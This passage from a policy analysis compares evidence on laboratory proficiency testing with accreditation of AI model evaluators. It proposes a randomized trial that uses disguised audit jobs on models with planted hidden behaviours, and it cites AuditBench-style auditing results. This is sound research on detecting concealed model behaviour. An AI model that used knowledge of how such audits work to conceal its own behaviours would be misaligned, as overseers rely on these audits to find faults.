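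Accreditation may not explain the gap between the groups either. Well-run laboratories are more likely to seek accreditation, and many of those without it were in small hospitals. Lawson and colleagues used earlier data, from 1988 to 1990, to compare laboratories in hospitals of similar size. Accredited laboratories did better in hospitals with 100 beds or more, but in smaller hospitals the differences were slight and not statistically significant. Lawson and colleagues, who were reviewing CAP's own programmes, acknowledge that none of their studies could identify the cause.

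An Austrian study by Buchta, Coucke and colleagues, *Evidence for the positive impact of ISO 9001 and ISO 15189 quality*, analysed more than 52,000 proficiency-test results in blood-group serology from 167 laboratories between 1999 and 2017. Laboratories with a quality system certified or accredited under international standards made errors in 0.7 per cent of results, compared with 1.4 per cent for the others. In laboratories that adopted such a system, the error rate fell from 1.3 per cent before adoption to 0.7 per cent afterwards.

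The before-and-after comparison largely removes the objection that good laboratories were good to begin with, but laboratories may have hired better staff or bought new equipment at the same time as they adopted a quality system. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047) and concerns test samples rather than patients' blood. Still, it is better evidence for accreditation than a simple comparison of two groups. Johnson, who studied the effects of accreditation on a single British tissue-typing laboratory, notes that there is little good data on the subject.

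Two findings hold up against the rival explanations. First, proficiency tests can identify laboratories that are persistently weak. Lawson and colleagues sorted about 5,000 chemistry laboratories into three groups each year from 1992 to 1994. If scores had depended only on luck, 0.8 per cent would have been in the lowest group all three years, but 5.1 per cent were. Second, when someone follows up a failure, the laboratory often finds a fault that would also have affected patients. The size of the effect on accuracy is still unknown, and so is the share of the national improvement that would have happened without CLIA.

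### Whether patients fare better

Improving a test's accuracy can harm patients if it makes the test too expensive. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (*Medical Care*, 1992) examined this problem for Pap smears. Supporters of the proposed rules expected fewer missed cancers, while opponents expected laboratories to raise their prices, so that fewer women, especially the poor and uninsured, would have the test.

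The researchers took an existing simulation of how cervical cancer develops and is detected, and added a model of how price affects access to screening. They assumed that with better laboratory work, the test would miss 5 per cent of abnormal smears instead of 15 per cent.

| Assumption about access | Invasive cancers prevented per 100,000 women |
|---|---|
| Price has no effect on screening | 66 |
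| Price has a moderate effect on screening | 11 |

Lost access therefore offset five-sixths of the benefit. Under other plausible assumptions, the rules could greatly reduce or greatly increase the number of cancers. The researchers recommended delaying the rules until there were better data on how often the test missed disease.

The simulation's result depended on two poorly known numbers, the fall in missed cases and the rise in price, and it did not measure CLIA's actual effects. The concern about price was reasonable, because the price of Pap tests rose sharply when New York tightened its own rules. The CDC's later rescreening study measured how often readers missed lesions, but it could not show whether proficiency testing helped, because it came before national testing of individual readers. Trends in cervical cancer since then would not settle the question either, because HPV tests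 came into use during the same period.

### What is known about AI evaluators

AI evaluators do not have decades of compulsory test scores to analyse, so the most relevant evidence comes from experiments on methods rather than comparisons of accredited and non-accredited evaluators.

The AuditBench results are the closest equivalent to proficiency-test scores for AI evaluators. The investigator, an AI agent, did much better with some tools than with others, so better methods can raise scores on known cases. But every run used the same agent, so the results cannot show whether an evaluator's qualifications or experience matter.

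In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with what models did after release, which is closer to checking patients' results. For prohibited content, their method predicted changes much better than the company's usual test, which links an evaluator's method to findings that were later confirmed. However, OpenAI was both the evaluator and the developer, and the same AI grader scored both the forecast and the outcome.

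Neither study measured whether people were safer as a result. An accurate report protects users only if the developer acts on it, and accreditation could reduce protection if it made evaluations much more expensive. Suppose evaluators test 100 models that each have a serious fault, and find 60 of the faults. If accreditation raises the detection rate to 80 per cent, but higher prices lead developers to have only 70 of the models evaluated, evaluators will find 56. A law requiring evaluation would prevent this drop in evaluations, but a voluntary scheme would not.

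Laboratories that test for inherited disorders of metabolism each use procedures they developed themselves, so they may be a better guide for AI evaluators than laboratories that measure potassium. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* analysed scores from 2004 to 2014, concentrating on 150 laboratories. Laboratories performed better on more recent samples but worse on samples with subtle findings, and a minority of them made most of the errors. If AI evaluators are similar, an accreditor may achieve more by finding and helping the few weak ones than by adding requirements for everyone.

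### A trial before accreditation becomes compulsory

Peterson and colleagues recommended following the same laboratories for several years and comparing their proficiency-test scores with their errors in routine work. By then it was too late to assign some American laboratories to a comparison group without oversight, but this is still possible for AI evaluators. California's register will not require evaluators to show that they can find problems, so a comparison group would become impossible only if a later law made accreditation compulsory.

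A trial could start with 20 evaluators that all want accreditation. The organisers would pair evaluators of similar size and skill, then toss a coin to decide which of each pair goes first. In the first year, the early group would go through inspection, take proficiency tests and correct any faults, while the late group carried on as usual. In the second year, cooperating developers would send every evaluator six test jobs disguised as ordinary commissions, four involving models with planted behaviours and two involving models without any. The late group would then begin accreditation.

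All the evaluators would agree at the start to receive some disguised jobs, without being told which ones. After each job, the organisers could ask the evaluator to guess whether it was real. If the guesses were no better than chance, the disguise probably worked.

The main outcome would be the share of planted behaviours that an evaluator correctly described in its final report. Reviewers would compare each report with the answer key without knowing which group the evaluator belonged to. They would also count false alarms on models without planted behaviours, since an evaluator could otherwise score well by reporting many faults in every model.

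This design deals with the explanations that make the laboratory evidence hard to interpret.

| Rival explanation | How the trial deals with it |
|---|---|
| Better tools | Both groups can adopt new tools during the two years |
| Weak evaluators leaving | Those that abandon accreditation still receive disguised jobs and count in their original group |
| Practice at the test | The outcome comes from disguised jobs, not from open proficiency tests |
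| Good evaluators seeking accreditation | All of them want it, and chance decides who goes first |

The main obstacle is the small number of evaluators. With ten evaluators in each group and four planted cases for each evaluator, the trial would have 40 cases per group. An evaluator that is good at one case is likely to be good at others, so if the correlation between an evaluator's results is 0.1, those 40 cases provide only as much information as about 31 independent ones (40 ÷ 1.3). Suppose evaluators without accreditation find half of the planted behaviours. The trial would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit only if accreditation raised that share to about 82 per cent. With 12 cases per evaluator, accreditation would still have to raise it to about 75 per cent. To detect a rise from 50 to 70 per cent with four cases each, the trial would need about 60 evaluators in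 total, which may be more than exist.

The organisers could add university groups, or count teams within a large organisation as separate participants, though colleagues would probably share what they learned from accreditation. They could also repeat the trial with new evaluators as the field grows and combine the results. If the first trial found no significant difference, that would not prove that accreditation was useless. The organisers should publish the range of effects that the results could not rule out.

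Cost is another constraint. At $300,000 each, the lowest estimate Brundage and colleagues gave for a limited audit, the 120 disguised jobs would cost $36 million. Jobs costing a tenth as much would reduce the total to $3.6 million, but they would fairly test only evaluators that normally do such short work. Developers would also have to supply convincing models and keep the tests secret for a year.

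For a modest extra cost, the trial could also show whether better evaluations lead to better decisions. The organisers could give the reports to experienced reviewers who did not know the answers, and ask whether they would release each model, delay it or ask for more tests. If accredited evaluators found more faults but reviewers made the same decisions, the reports might be too vague to use. The organisers should also record what each group charged and how many ordinary commissions it received, so that lawmakers would not have to guess the effect on price, as they did with Pap smears.
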